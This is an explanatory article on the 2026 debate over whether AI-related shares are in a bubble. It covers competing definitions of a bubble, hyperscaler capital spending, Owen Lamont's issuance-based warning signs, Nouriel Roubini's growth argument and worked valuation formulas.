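# The dispute over an AI investment bubble, the concentration of market value and the risk to pensions

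## What a bubble is and how the AI boom grew

The AI boom is the rise in spending on artificial intelligence, and in the prices of AI-related shares, that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. A few technology companies now spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres and chips, and their shares make up a large part of the US stock market. As of December 2026, economists and investors hold three main views of the boom. Some believe AI shares are in a bubble, meaning that prices are so far above what future profits can justify that a large fall is likely. Others believe prices reflect earnings, including profits the companies already make. A third group expects the technology to succeed but many of its investors to lose money.

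Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor at the University of Chicago, told *Fortune* in January 2026 that the US market was not in an AI bubble. By November he put the chance that it was at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, disagrees. His article *The AI boom is not a bubble* (Roubini, 2026) grants that the worries about financing and about scandals at technology firms are valid but considers the risk of a bubble exaggerated. In January he expected AI to lift US growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade, according to *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (Bloomberg, 2026). Those who point to earnings can also cite the bank Barclays, which expects AI to supply 75% of next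 year's profit growth in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026).

Some people who think the AI boom is a bubble still expect the technology to be useful. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation among three economists, Jared Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble" and in the same answer said AI would likely bring large productivity gains. Paul Krugman recalled the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, saying that the internet proved as important as promised but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. Jason Furman said he takes different sides on different days.

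### Competing definitions

Part of the dispute is only about what the word "bubble" means. In everyday use, a bubble is a price above fundamental value, which is the value today of all the cash a share will ever pay its owner, discounted for time and risk. Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist, uses a stricter definition. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a price that turned out too high was a bubble only if somebody had a method for identifying such prices beforehand, and Fama does not believe that anybody has one. CIO's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* recounts an experiment he likes to cite, in which Stanford professors marked the bubbles on charts of agricultural prices and then learned that the data were random.

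Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, described a bubble in *Bubbles in History* (2018) as a process in which a sharp rise in price creates expectations of further rises and draws in new buyers, most of whom want to profit from reselling the asset and care little about what it earns. He distinguished this from a boom, a longer and gentler rise in prices, production and profits that may subside without a crisis. In his history of manias, the process starts when some event causes a real change in the economic outlook. People then seize the new opportunities for profit and overdo it, as he put it in the chapter *Financial Crisis*.

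The economic historians William Quinn and John Turner define a bubble as a long rise in price that then implodes, an even simpler definition that they borrow from Kindleberger in *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their book *Boom and Bust*. They avoid the test of fundamental value because it leads to lengthy arguments about whether an episode was a "real" bubble. They accept that this means nobody can identify a bubble with certainty until it has burst. By their definition, nobody can be certain in December 2026 whether AI is a bubble.

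Whether a stock counts as a bubble can depend on the definition, as an example from Furman shows. In April 2017 he judged the carmaker Tesla to be a bubble, because its market value had overtaken those of Ford and General Motors while it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and they made roughly ten million. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%. By Fama's definition Furman was wrong, since the decline his call implied did not come. By the everyday definition Tesla may have been above its fundamental value all along, and a critic could go on saying so indefinitely. By Kindleberger's, the answer would depend on why people were buying. Furman himself concedes that no later collapse could make his 2017 call correct.

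*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested Fama's claim about prediction. It examined all 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry had returned at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Over the following two years these industries did about as well as the market on average, so Fama was right that a steep rise alone does not predict poor returns. But the risk of a crash, defined as a fall of 40% within two years, was higher after larger gains. The probability was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50%, 53% for those that had beaten it by 100%, and 80% for those that had beaten it by 150%.

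Both results can hold because some industries never crash and the others tend to keep rising for months first. US health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for three more years. In the 21 episodes that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after first meeting the 100% threshold, at a level 30% higher. An investor who recognised the danger could therefore miss further gains by selling at once. Greenwood and colleagues also found that some features of a run-up, such as rising volatility and heavy sales of new shares, helped to separate the episodes that crashed from the rest. The sample of forty cases is small, and the cases are not all independent, because four are technology industries in the late 1990s that were part of one event. A second sample, of industry sectors in other countries between 1985 and 2014, showed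 the same pattern.

Published odds of an AI bubble do not all measure the same thing. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that economists at London Business School and Cambridge used 170 years of financial journalism to put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 as high as 97%, though other statistical methods in the same research gave different estimates. Lamont's 70% is based on different signs, including overvaluation and inflows of new money.

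### Share prices and overbuilding

Bernstein's suspicion began with spending rather than share prices. He and his co-author Ryan Cummings found a gap between what the AI companies and their suppliers were spending and the earnings they could plausibly expect. That gap is evidence of overbuilding, which means adding more physical capacity than customers will pay enough to use. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment cycle reaches this point because companies keep building until the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A period of lower investment follows.

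Overbuilding and a share bubble often occur together. Quinn and Turner recall the half-built houses across Ireland after the housing bubble of the 2000s. But either can occur alone. The South Sea bubble of 1720 grew out of a scheme to reduce Britain's public debt and left no surplus canals or factories. Conversely, a company might build data centres for customers who arrive five years late. It would have overbuilt and might lose money on the project, but if investors had doubted the plan from the start and priced the shares accordingly, there would have been no bubble in the shares.

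The distinction matters for AI because the large companies paying for the data centres may not have the most stretched share prices. S&P Global found that the rest of the S&P 500 was more expensive than these companies when price-to-earnings ratios were compared with their historical levels.

### Fundamental value

For a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate forever, fundamental value has a simple formula:

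price = D / (r − g)

D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for bearing risk, and g is the dividend's yearly growth rate. The formula adds up the present values of an endless series of dividends. Next year's dividend is worth D / (1 + r) today, the following year's D(1 + g) / (1 + r)², and each later term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + r). The sum is finite only if g is smaller than r.

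If D = 1, r = 8% and investors expect growth of 4%, the share is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 25. If they come to expect 6%, it is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 50. Two more percentage points of expected growth double the price, although next year's dividend is the same.

The required return has a similar effect. Lamont thinks the case for overvaluation is stronger than it was in January, partly because long-term interest rates, after inflation, have risen by about one percentage point. Such a rise affects shares that depend on fast growth more. If it takes r from 8% to 9%, the share with 4% growth falls by a fifth, from 25 to 20, and the share with 6% growth falls by a third, from 50 to about 33.

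Share prices also depend more on the distant future when expected growth is higher. The first ten years of dividends account for 31% of the price at 4% growth, but only 17% at 6%. Two analysts can accept every figure a company has reported and still disagree by a factor of two about what its shares are worth. Much of the AI dispute is a disagreement of this kind, and one quarter's results do little to settle it.

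The formula does not fit young AI companies directly, since they may pay no dividend for years and may for a time grow faster than any sensible r. Analysts usually forecast the years of fast growth one at a time and apply the formula to the slower growth afterwards. The wide range of possible outcomes is a harder problem. Furman speaks of "small probabilities of infinity", where even a modest chance that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes to dominate the economy could justify its valuation. Suppose a share has a 5% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 95% chance of being worth 10. Its expected value is 59.5. A buyer who pays that price has not overpaid, but has a 95% chance of losing 83% of the money.

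A crash does not prove that there was a bubble in the everyday sense. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch give the example of people who bought shares in the radio company RCA in 1929. These buyers may have been foolish, or they may have made a reasoned estimate of future cash that turned out too high, and the two look the same in hindsight.

### From users to chip makers

The cash that could justify AI share prices must ultimately come from users. Households and businesses pay AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for subscriptions and for metered use of their models. The AI companies rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. One of the largest rental contracts is OpenAI's commitment to the cloud company Oracle, worth $60 billion a year according to S&P Global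 (2025). The hyperscalers buy chips, chiefly from Nvidia but also from AMD, and pay for buildings and electricity. Their position in the middle of this chain has strengthened. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

In practice, one company can occupy several links in the chain. According to a March research note from S&P Global (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are designing their own chips and training their own models, so a user's payment to Google for its Gemini model may pass through most of the chain without leaving the company. Meta also uses its data centres for its own products.

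Money can also enter the chain from sources other than users. An AI company can pay its computing bill with cash from investors, and a hyperscaler can buy chips with advertising profits or borrowed money. Some suppliers fund their own customers, which is called circular financing. High sales at a chip maker therefore show that its customers are spending, but not whether users are paying enough to cover that spending.

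Accounting widens the difference, because a chip maker counts a sale as revenue at once while the buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's expected life. Google says this is generally six years for its servers and networking equipment, and between seven and 40 years for its data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). So during a rapid build-out, the seller reports its profits before most of the buyer's costs appear.

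### What the hyperscalers spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Charles Fitzgerald tracks the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft on the site Platformonomics. The 2023 total comes from the second-quarter edition of *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the 2024 and 2025 totals come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

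| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% |
| 2026 (companies' October guidance) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% |

Spending in 2026 will be about 4.7 times what it was in 2023, an average increase of 68% a year. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

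Other published totals differ mainly in which companies and what spending they include. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reaches $828 billion by taking the top of each company's range and adding up to $88 billion from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* includes Oracle, and notes that some companies count finance leases (in effect, equipment bought on credit) and others don't. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share for five companies at roughly 75%. If that share still holds, the four companies' AI spending in 2026 is around $550 billion.

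Forecasters do not expect such growth to last. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending levels off like this, the hyperscalers' suppliers as a group could no longer count on them for growth.

### Main events, 2022–2026

- **End of 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT, after which hyperscaler spending "ballooned", in the words of an analyst quoted by CIO Dive.
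- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, the model from which Epoch AI dates capex growth of 70% a year.
- **September 2025:** Oracle reports that its contracted future revenue has more than tripled, to $455 billion.
- **October 2025:** Bernstein and Cummings warn of an AI bubble in *The New York Times*.
- **June 2026:** SpaceX sells shares to the public for the first time.
- **6 October 2026:** The S&P 500 sets a record, with its companies worth roughly $70 trillion.
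- **7 October 2026:** Investors warn of a bubble, reports Rao (2026), in *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*.
- **30 October 2026:** Companies in the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index, lose more than $1 trillion in market value in a day.
- **30 October 2026:** Five companies' AI commitments pass $3 trillion, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.
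- **12 November 2026:** Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive of Nvidia.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic sells shares to the public for the first time; by Roubini's account the price soars for only a day.
- **20 November 2026:** The S&P 500 closes more than 11% below its October record.
- **23 November 2026:** Nvidia reinstates Huang and the S&P 500 gains about 5%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*.
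- **3 December 2026:** RealClearPolitics' *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026) lists Roubini's essay, written for Project Syndicate.

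## The case that AI shares are in a bubble

Owen Lamont looks for four signs of a stock market bubble, which he calls the four horsemen of the bubble apocalypse: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will rise further, heavy sales of new shares by companies, and money coming in from new investors. In January 2026 he saw three of them and said there was no bubble, but in November he saw all four.

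Lamont (2024), in *No we are not in a bubble yet*, defines a bubble more narrowly than most people do. Prices must be rising because they have already risen, many investors must recognise that they are too high, and there must be heavy trading by people who buy anyway because they hope to resell at a profit. The definition does not require a crash, so his 70% is the chance that this process is under way, not the chance of a collapse.

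### How Lamont measures the signs

Lamont judges overvaluation by comparing share prices with profits and bond yields, and by asking whether respected finance professors are calling the market too expensive. He uses surveys to measure bubble beliefs. In 2024 he looked for at least 65% of individual investors in a long-running Yale survey to say that share prices were too high. The issuance sign is present when companies issue more shares, by value, than they buy back over twelve months. Inflows are the hardest sign to measure because new investors enter the market in a different way each time. In the 1990s they bought mutual funds, and in 2021 they bought shares and options directly.

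In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont checked for four signs of a bubble as of December 2025. He found that investors believed there was a bubble, citing an October survey in which 67% of individual investors said the market was overvalued. He also found inflows of money into shares. Foreign investors had bought about 1% of all US shares, net, in a year, and Americans had moved more money from bank accounts to brokerage accounts in March 2025 than in February 2021, during the previous boom in small investors' trading. He judged overvaluation "plausibly present" and heavy share issuance absent. Lamont gives most weight to these last two signs, which are easier to compare across decades, so he concluded that there was no bubble.

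### Why he treats companies as informed sellers

Lamont divides traders into the "smart money", who use all available information to trade for profit, and everybody else, including small investors and index funds. Hedge funds are the usual example of smart money, but Lamont thinks companies may be better at such trading when they buy and sell their own shares.

In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, Lamont explains why, using the example of a company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $1. Suppose enthusiasts bid the share price up to $2. The company can sell them 100 new shares for $200 and buy 200 more carrots. It then has 300 carrots and 200 shares, so each share is worth $1.50. The old shareholders have gained 50 cents a share at the expense of the new ones.

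A company can also sell overpriced shares more safely than a short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. When shares in the video-game retailer GameStop rose from about $4 in mid-2020 to more than $300 in January 2021, short sellers lost heavily and withdrew. GameStop, which had been buying back shares when the price was low, now sold new ones. From the end of 2021, its shares did far worse than the S&P 500.

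The evidence on individual companies is strong. Lamont cites a 2006 study by Mark Bradshaw, Scott Richardson and Richard Sloan, in which companies that issued shares later did much worse than others and companies that bought them back did modestly better. Greenwood and colleagues found that heavy share sales helped to distinguish the industries that crashed from the rest, which also supports Lamont.

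There is much less evidence for the market as a whole. Lamont counts three US bubbles in the past century, which peaked in 1929, 2000 and 2021, and he grants that fewer economists accept the last. It is also unclear how much executives know. In 2000, while technology companies were selling shares heavily, more than 80% of chief financial officers said their own shares were undervalued. Lamont concludes that one should watch what executives do and ignore what they say. But if some of them meant what they said, their sales did not reflect an informed judgement that prices were too high.

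### His change of mind

In March 2024 Lamont thought the market was nowhere near a bubble, though he put the chance of one within five years at 30% to 45%. Three bubbles in a century imply about a 15% chance of one in any five-year period, and he doubled or tripled that because of the excitement about AI.

In January 2026, Lamont still saw no bubble because companies were not issuing shares. US companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their shares in a year, and he told Fortune (2026) that he did not see "the smart money as acting like there's a bubble". His *Bubble Watch, Part 3* (2025) found that four of the five most valuable Nasdaq companies had been increasing their share counts up to March 2000, but only one of the five largest US companies was doing so in November 2025.

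Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reports that by June Lamont was uneasy because the returns of individual shares around the world were diverging as they had at the dot-com peak. His measure of this spread averages 7.6% a month. It reached 15.6% in May, compared with 18.2% in December 1999. The memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix rose by 88% and 79% that May. Each had started the month with less than 1% of the world index, yet together they accounted for 17% of its gain. Lamont did not yet call this a bubble, because a real change in the two companies' prospects could also explain it.

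*The smart money is selling equity*, a November post from Acadian Asset Management, put net issuance over the previous twelve months at $2.4 trillion, or 3.1% of total market value. That was still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. SpaceX accounted for $2.2 trillion of the total, as the method counts it at its full market value. The table gives the figures as Lichtenberg reported them, with the last row calculated by subtraction. The Magnificent Seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla.

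| Net issuance, twelve months to November | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US companies | −$397 billion | −$69 billion | +$2.4 trillion |
| All except SpaceX | −$397 billion | −$69 billion | +$192 billion |
| Magnificent Seven | −$144 billion | – | +$276 billion |
| All others | −$253 billion | – | −$84 billion |

Lamont's figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile. The $1 trillion of buybacks comes from his *Bubble Watch, Part 2*, which cites the research firm Morningstar. In December 2025 he put net buybacks at about $500 billion, but in the November 2026 series they are $69 billion. Counting new listings at full value would explain most of that gap, since the companies that listed in 2025 were worth about $400 billion. On the newer measure, companies bought back only slightly more stock than they issued, even when Lamont was denying that there was a bubble. Without SpaceX, the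 swing since then is about $260 billion, or a third of one percent of the market.

### Whether one company makes a wave

Lamont calls the SpaceX question "tough". He told Lichtenberg that one company is not enough for a wave of issuance, but that waves may be concentrated too in a market where a few companies are so large.

Counting SpaceX at full value makes the signal look stronger than it is. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling less than 5% of its shares, while companies usually sell 15% to 20%, according to 董's *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*, a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg. Counting only that cash reduces net issuance to roughly $270 billion, or 0.3% of the market. Insiders kept the rest of the shares, and unsold shares are poor evidence that informed people are selling. Lamont also counted earlier listings at full value, so his comparison with 1999 and 2021 uses one method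 throughout. But those listings probably involved a larger share of each company.

Federal Reserve data show the same change of direction without this problem. According to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026), net share issuance by US companies outside finance ran at an annual rate of $613 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against minus $603 billion in 2023. That rate is equivalent to about $153 billion in the quarter itself, and SpaceX's $75 billion would be about half of that. Net issuance had already reached an annual rate of $205 billion in the first quarter, before SpaceX listed, so the change of direction did not depend on SpaceX, although its size did.

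Earlier in the year, Lamont described in *Waiting for the IPO wave* what would persuade him. A listing by only one of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would not be a wave, he wrote, just as the record listing of the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019 was little guide to share prices in general. If all three listed at $1 trillion each, he would call it a wave, because $3 trillion of new listings would match 1999 relative to the size of the market. SpaceX, at $2.2 trillion, and Anthropic, at about $1 trillion, have now reached that total between them.

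### Why the companies are selling

Lamont says the sales may have happened because executives think the market is overpriced, or because they need money to build data centres. He is not sure which, and says it "could be both".

The table suggests that companies are selling shares in large part because they need money. Excluding SpaceX, the Magnificent Seven's net share issuance was larger than the whole market's, because all other companies together were still buying back more shares than they issued. Alphabet and Meta, two of the biggest builders of data centres, switched from buying back shares to selling them, and Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion for its AI spending. If high prices were the main motive, companies with no data centres to build should be selling too, especially since S&P Global found their shares more expensive by historical standards than those of the big AI spenders.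 However, these companies have cut their net buybacks by two-thirds in two years.

A need for money does not explain why a company sells shares when it could borrow. 董 reports one explanation: selling shares has become cheap compared with borrowing, with the S&P 500 at about 25 times earnings. A company that needs cash and chooses shares for this reason is responding to a high share price, even if its executives have no opinion on whether the price is too high. This makes it hard to separate the need for money from the high share price as explanations for the sale.

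Lamont's own example of issuance without a bubble is the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when banks sold shares because they were short of cash, and regulators forced some of them to. But bank shares were cheap at the time, unlike technology shares in 2026. In December 2025 Lamont also said that one thing he would expect in a full-blown bubble was the Magnificent Seven issuing $1 trillion of shares to fund their capital expenditure. He evidently did not think then that the need for money made such sales harmless. They have issued $276 billion, a little over a quarter of that amount.

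*The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) quotes the more favourable view that companies tend to sell shares when demand for them is strong, profits are growing well and investors are willing to take risks. All of these can be true of a healthy boom. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research studied about 12,000 listings over 40 years. According to 董, he found that the S&P 500's median gain in the year after a large IPO was 8%, and that the index fell in about one case in five. These returns are worse than usual but do not suggest that a crash normally follows.

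New shares could also push prices down even if the sellers have no special information, because investors have to find the money to buy them. The investment firm GMO estimates that the extra supply could lower US share prices by 15% to 20% over 30 months, depending on how fast existing owners sell.

### What would make Lamont certain

Lamont is 70% sure that AI shares are in a bubble. To be certain, he would need to see, among other things, a successful Anthropic IPO and hundreds of smaller ones, at about five a week.

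Anthropic listed the day after *Fortune* published Lamont's conditions. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on the first day. The average for a US IPO is about 19%, and at the height of past bubbles many shares doubled. Blakeley's *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion at $83 a share, and that the price closed at $97 on the first day but soon slid to about $85. The sale succeeded for the company, but investors who bought at that close were down 12%. Lamont expected the listing to lift net issuance above its 2021 peak in any case.

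The smaller IPOs are harder to judge. The US had 90 IPOs in 2025, compared with 311 in 2021 and 677 in 1996. 董 puts the number for 2026 at about 160 by mid-June, or nearly seven a week, which seems to meet the condition. But that figure may not be comparable with Lamont's historical counts, which leave out very cheap shares and shell companies, and in November he had not yet seen a wave of IPOs.

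Even if both conditions were met, prices could still rise for years. The Japanese telephone company NTT listed in February 1987, and the Japanese bubble did not burst until early 1990. The browser company Netscape listed in August 1995, more than four years before the dot-com peak.

### What fund managers are doing

Professional investors have begun to reduce their holdings of technology shares. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, fund managers' net overweight in the sector fell to 12% from 37% a month earlier, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. The net overweight is the percentage of managers who hold a higher proportion of technology shares than their benchmark index, minus the percentage who hold a lower proportion.

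A year earlier, the proportion of managers in the same survey who called global shares overvalued had been the highest since 1998. Many of them evidently stayed invested, which is consistent with Lamont's second sign, that people think prices are too high but expect them to rise further. The November cut suggests that fewer managers now expect further gains, but it is weak evidence that prices had been too high, because some managers may only have been reacting to the plunge in technology shares on 30 October. Even after the cut, more managers were overweight in technology shares than underweight.

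### How expensive the market is

The best-known measure of overvaluation is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, developed by the economist Robert Shiller. It divides the price of a share index by the average of the past ten years' inflation-adjusted profits, so that one unusual year does not distort the result. Lamont put it at 40 in January 2026, compared with 45 at the dot-com peak and above 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. In Shiller's data it peaked at about 33 in 1929, so US shares are more expensive on this measure than they were before that year's crash.

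The ten-year average makes shares look more expensive when profits have grown quickly. If profits have risen by 10% a year after inflation, the average is 68% of the latest year's profit, so a CAPE of 40 is equivalent to an ordinary price-earnings ratio of 27.

Shiller and John Campbell found that high readings tended to come before poor returns over the next ten years. Over shorter periods, valuation is a bad guide to when prices will fall. In 1996 Lamont argued in his research that the market was overvalued, but over the next few years the S&P 500 doubled and the Nasdaq tripled.

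Shares can also be valued against bonds. In December 2025 Lamont estimated that investors could expect shares to return 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points a year more than government bonds, after inflation. This premium had been zero or negative around 2000, and the difference was part of the reason he did not think the market was in a bubble in 2025. Long-term interest rates have risen by one point since his estimate. If share prices had stayed the same relative to profits, that rise would have cut the premium to between 0.6 and 1.6 points, closer to its level in 2000 but still above it.

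The forecasts that investors use to justify prices worried Lamont more. Since 1985 analysts have predicted average profit growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, but actual growth has been about 7%. In June 2026 they expected 20.2%, more than the 18.6% they expected at the peak in 2000. Over five years, growth of 20.2% would multiply profits by 2.5, while growth of 7% would multiply them by 1.4. An investor who pays a price based on 20.2% growth will have paid far too much if profits grow by only 7%. The analysts could be right this time, but their past forecasts are a reason to doubt it.

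Lamont still considers the evidence of overvaluation incomplete. In November he said the market might be overvalued but was "not absurdly overvalued". His definition of a bubble requires an asset to be obviously overvalued, so the 70% figure depends heavily on the other signs, above all issuance.

In *Valuing AI*, Jeremy Grantham of GMO (2026) defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, a level that prices seldom reach. By this test US shares have been in a bubble for a long time, and he predicts that "the bubble will burst and the price will return to its historic level". He bases this prediction on a study of more than 300 such episodes across many kinds of asset, in which he found only a few lasting changes of trend, including oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market.

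Grantham's rule is clearer than Lamont's checklist, and anybody with the price data can apply it. But he says only that prices will fall "sooner or later", and an investor who sold when his test first showed a bubble would have missed the gains since. The rule also uses only prices, so if AI raises profits permanently, the old trend will be the wrong standard, as it was for oil.

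## The case that prices reflect real earnings

Economists and investors who deny that AI is a bubble tend to base their case on profits or economic growth, whereas Grantham uses only past prices. Profits have risen so quickly that some technology shares have become cheaper relative to earnings even as their prices rose. Nouriel Roubini's argument depends more on growth in the whole economy.

### Roubini's argument

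Roubini's December essay opens by noting that the S&P 500 had just had a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, and the Nasdaq-100 had briefly been in a bear market, a fall of at least 20%. He blames these falls chiefly on the brief removal of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the world's second most valuable company. He accepts that Nvidia's problems raise concerns about circular financing, which he says the company uses to support demand for its own chips. But he thinks warnings of a collapse in technology valuations are misplaced.

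Nouriel Roubini had been making the optimistic case for a year. *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini breaks with the crowd on the AI bubble* (Roytburg and Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he predicted a "growth recession" (a period of weak growth) but no market crash. According to the blogger David Rosh Pina's summary of his reasoning, heavy investment in data centres and advanced computing raises productivity, which eases inflation and lifts the growth rate that the US economy can sustain from about 2% a year to about 4%. Profits have already held up well despite tariffs. If the productivity boom continues, high share prices need not imply a bubble.

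Roubini also said in January that the gains from AI could outweigh the combined drag of tariffs, fiscal risks and geopolitical shocks by four to one, according to Bloomberg.

In September Roubini named four risks: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an escalation of the Iran war, rising bond yields and a stock market correction. 卜's *“末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫*, a Chinese account of the interview, quotes him as saying that the world was nonetheless in a real investment boom. Because he had already named a correction as a risk, the fall in November does not contradict him, and a moderate fall in prices cannot settle whether he is right.

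His argument is weakest where it moves from economic growth to share prices. In the earlier example, a share doubled from 25 to 50 when its expected growth rose permanently from 4% to 6%. If growth returns to 4% after ten years, the share is worth only about 29, or 17% more than its original value. Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which would reduce the gain.

A decade of rapid growth would justify only a modest rise in the market as a whole. To justify a much larger rise in AI shares, the growth would have to last for decades, or AI companies would have to capture an unusually large part of it.

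### What the companies earn

Nvidia's profits are the best evidence that prices reflect real earnings. On 17 November 2026 the company announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. It kept 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July, so sales grew by 20% in three months.

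The other large technology companies are very profitable too. The think tank AEI puts the average return on equity of the Magnificent Seven at about 46%, meaning that a year's profit is nearly half of shareholders' capital in the business. It contrasts them with the fibre-optic companies of the late 1990s, which investors valued by the number of cities they promised to serve. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz, made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (Subran, 2025), calling AI "less a bubble and more a boom".

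However, profits do not explain all of the movement in Nvidia's share price. The shares closed at $239.20 on 6 October and at $125.50 on 20 November, three days after the company reported that its revenue had doubled. *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back* (Kaul, 2026) reports that they rose 31.5% on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang and fell 5.9% the day after. In *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that anyone who thinks Huang is essential to the AI boom must also think the boom is a bubble. If customers buy chips because the chips earn them money, they should keep buying them under another chief executive.

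But Huang's departure could also have changed what investors expected Nvidia to earn. Baker himself thinks a successor would have faced closer scrutiny of the company's deals with its customers, which would have reduced sales. If so, it was reasonable for the share price to fall when Huang left and recover when he returned. That would also mean, however, that some of Nvidia's profit depends on those deals. Other AI companies were less directly affected. *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors said Anthropic's business was intact, although the wider AI story was under strain.

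### Price-earnings ratios in 2000 and now

A forward price-earnings ratio divides a company's market value by the profit that analysts expect over the next year. The Nasdaq-100's ratio was 60 in 2000 and 32 when the newsletter The Daily Upside compared the two periods during the AI boom. An investor paying $100 at the later ratio was buying $3.13 of expected yearly profit, compared with $1.67 in 2000.

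Price-earnings ratios have both risen and fallen since the boom began. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that ratios in the AI industry were rising but still well below their dot-com peaks. *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* (O'Mahony, 2026) reports that valuations in the US technology sector had fallen by September 2026, while the market continued to rise.

A price-to-earnings ratio falls while prices rise if profits grow faster than prices. Suppose a share costs $100 and the company earns $4 a share, a ratio of 25. If profit rises by half to $6 and the price rises by 30% to $130, the ratio drops to about 22. A forward ratio can also fall before the company has earned anything more, because analysts have raised their forecasts.

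US shares look almost as expensive as they did in 2000 on Shiller's CAPE, but on the forward ratio the Nasdaq-100 looks about half as expensive as it did then. The measures differ partly because CAPE averages ten years of profits, which gives little weight to a recent surge, whereas the forward ratio relies on the surge lasting at least another year. They also cover different companies, and in 2000 the most extreme prices were in technology.

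Optimistic forecasts can make the forward ratio too low, but over a single year the effect is small. If analysts expect profits to grow by 20% but they grow by only 7%, a ratio of 32 should have been about 36. But if profits collapsed to half the forecast, the true ratio would be 64, higher than in 2000.

### Why uncertainty can justify a high price

University of Chicago finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer a different defence of high prices in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). They argue that a company is worth more when investors are less certain how profitable it will be, even if the average forecast is the same.

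The formula for fundamental value, D / (r − g), shows why. The share in the earlier example is worth 25 if growth is certain to be 4%. Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. It still averages 4%, but the two possible values are

1 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7 and 1 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 50.

The average of the two values is 33.3, so uncertainty about growth has raised the share's value by a third. If the two possible growth rates are 1% and 7%, the values are 14.3 and 100, and the average is about 57. The price can't fall below zero on bad news, but there is no such limit on how far it can rise on good news, because the value increases ever more steeply as g approaches r.

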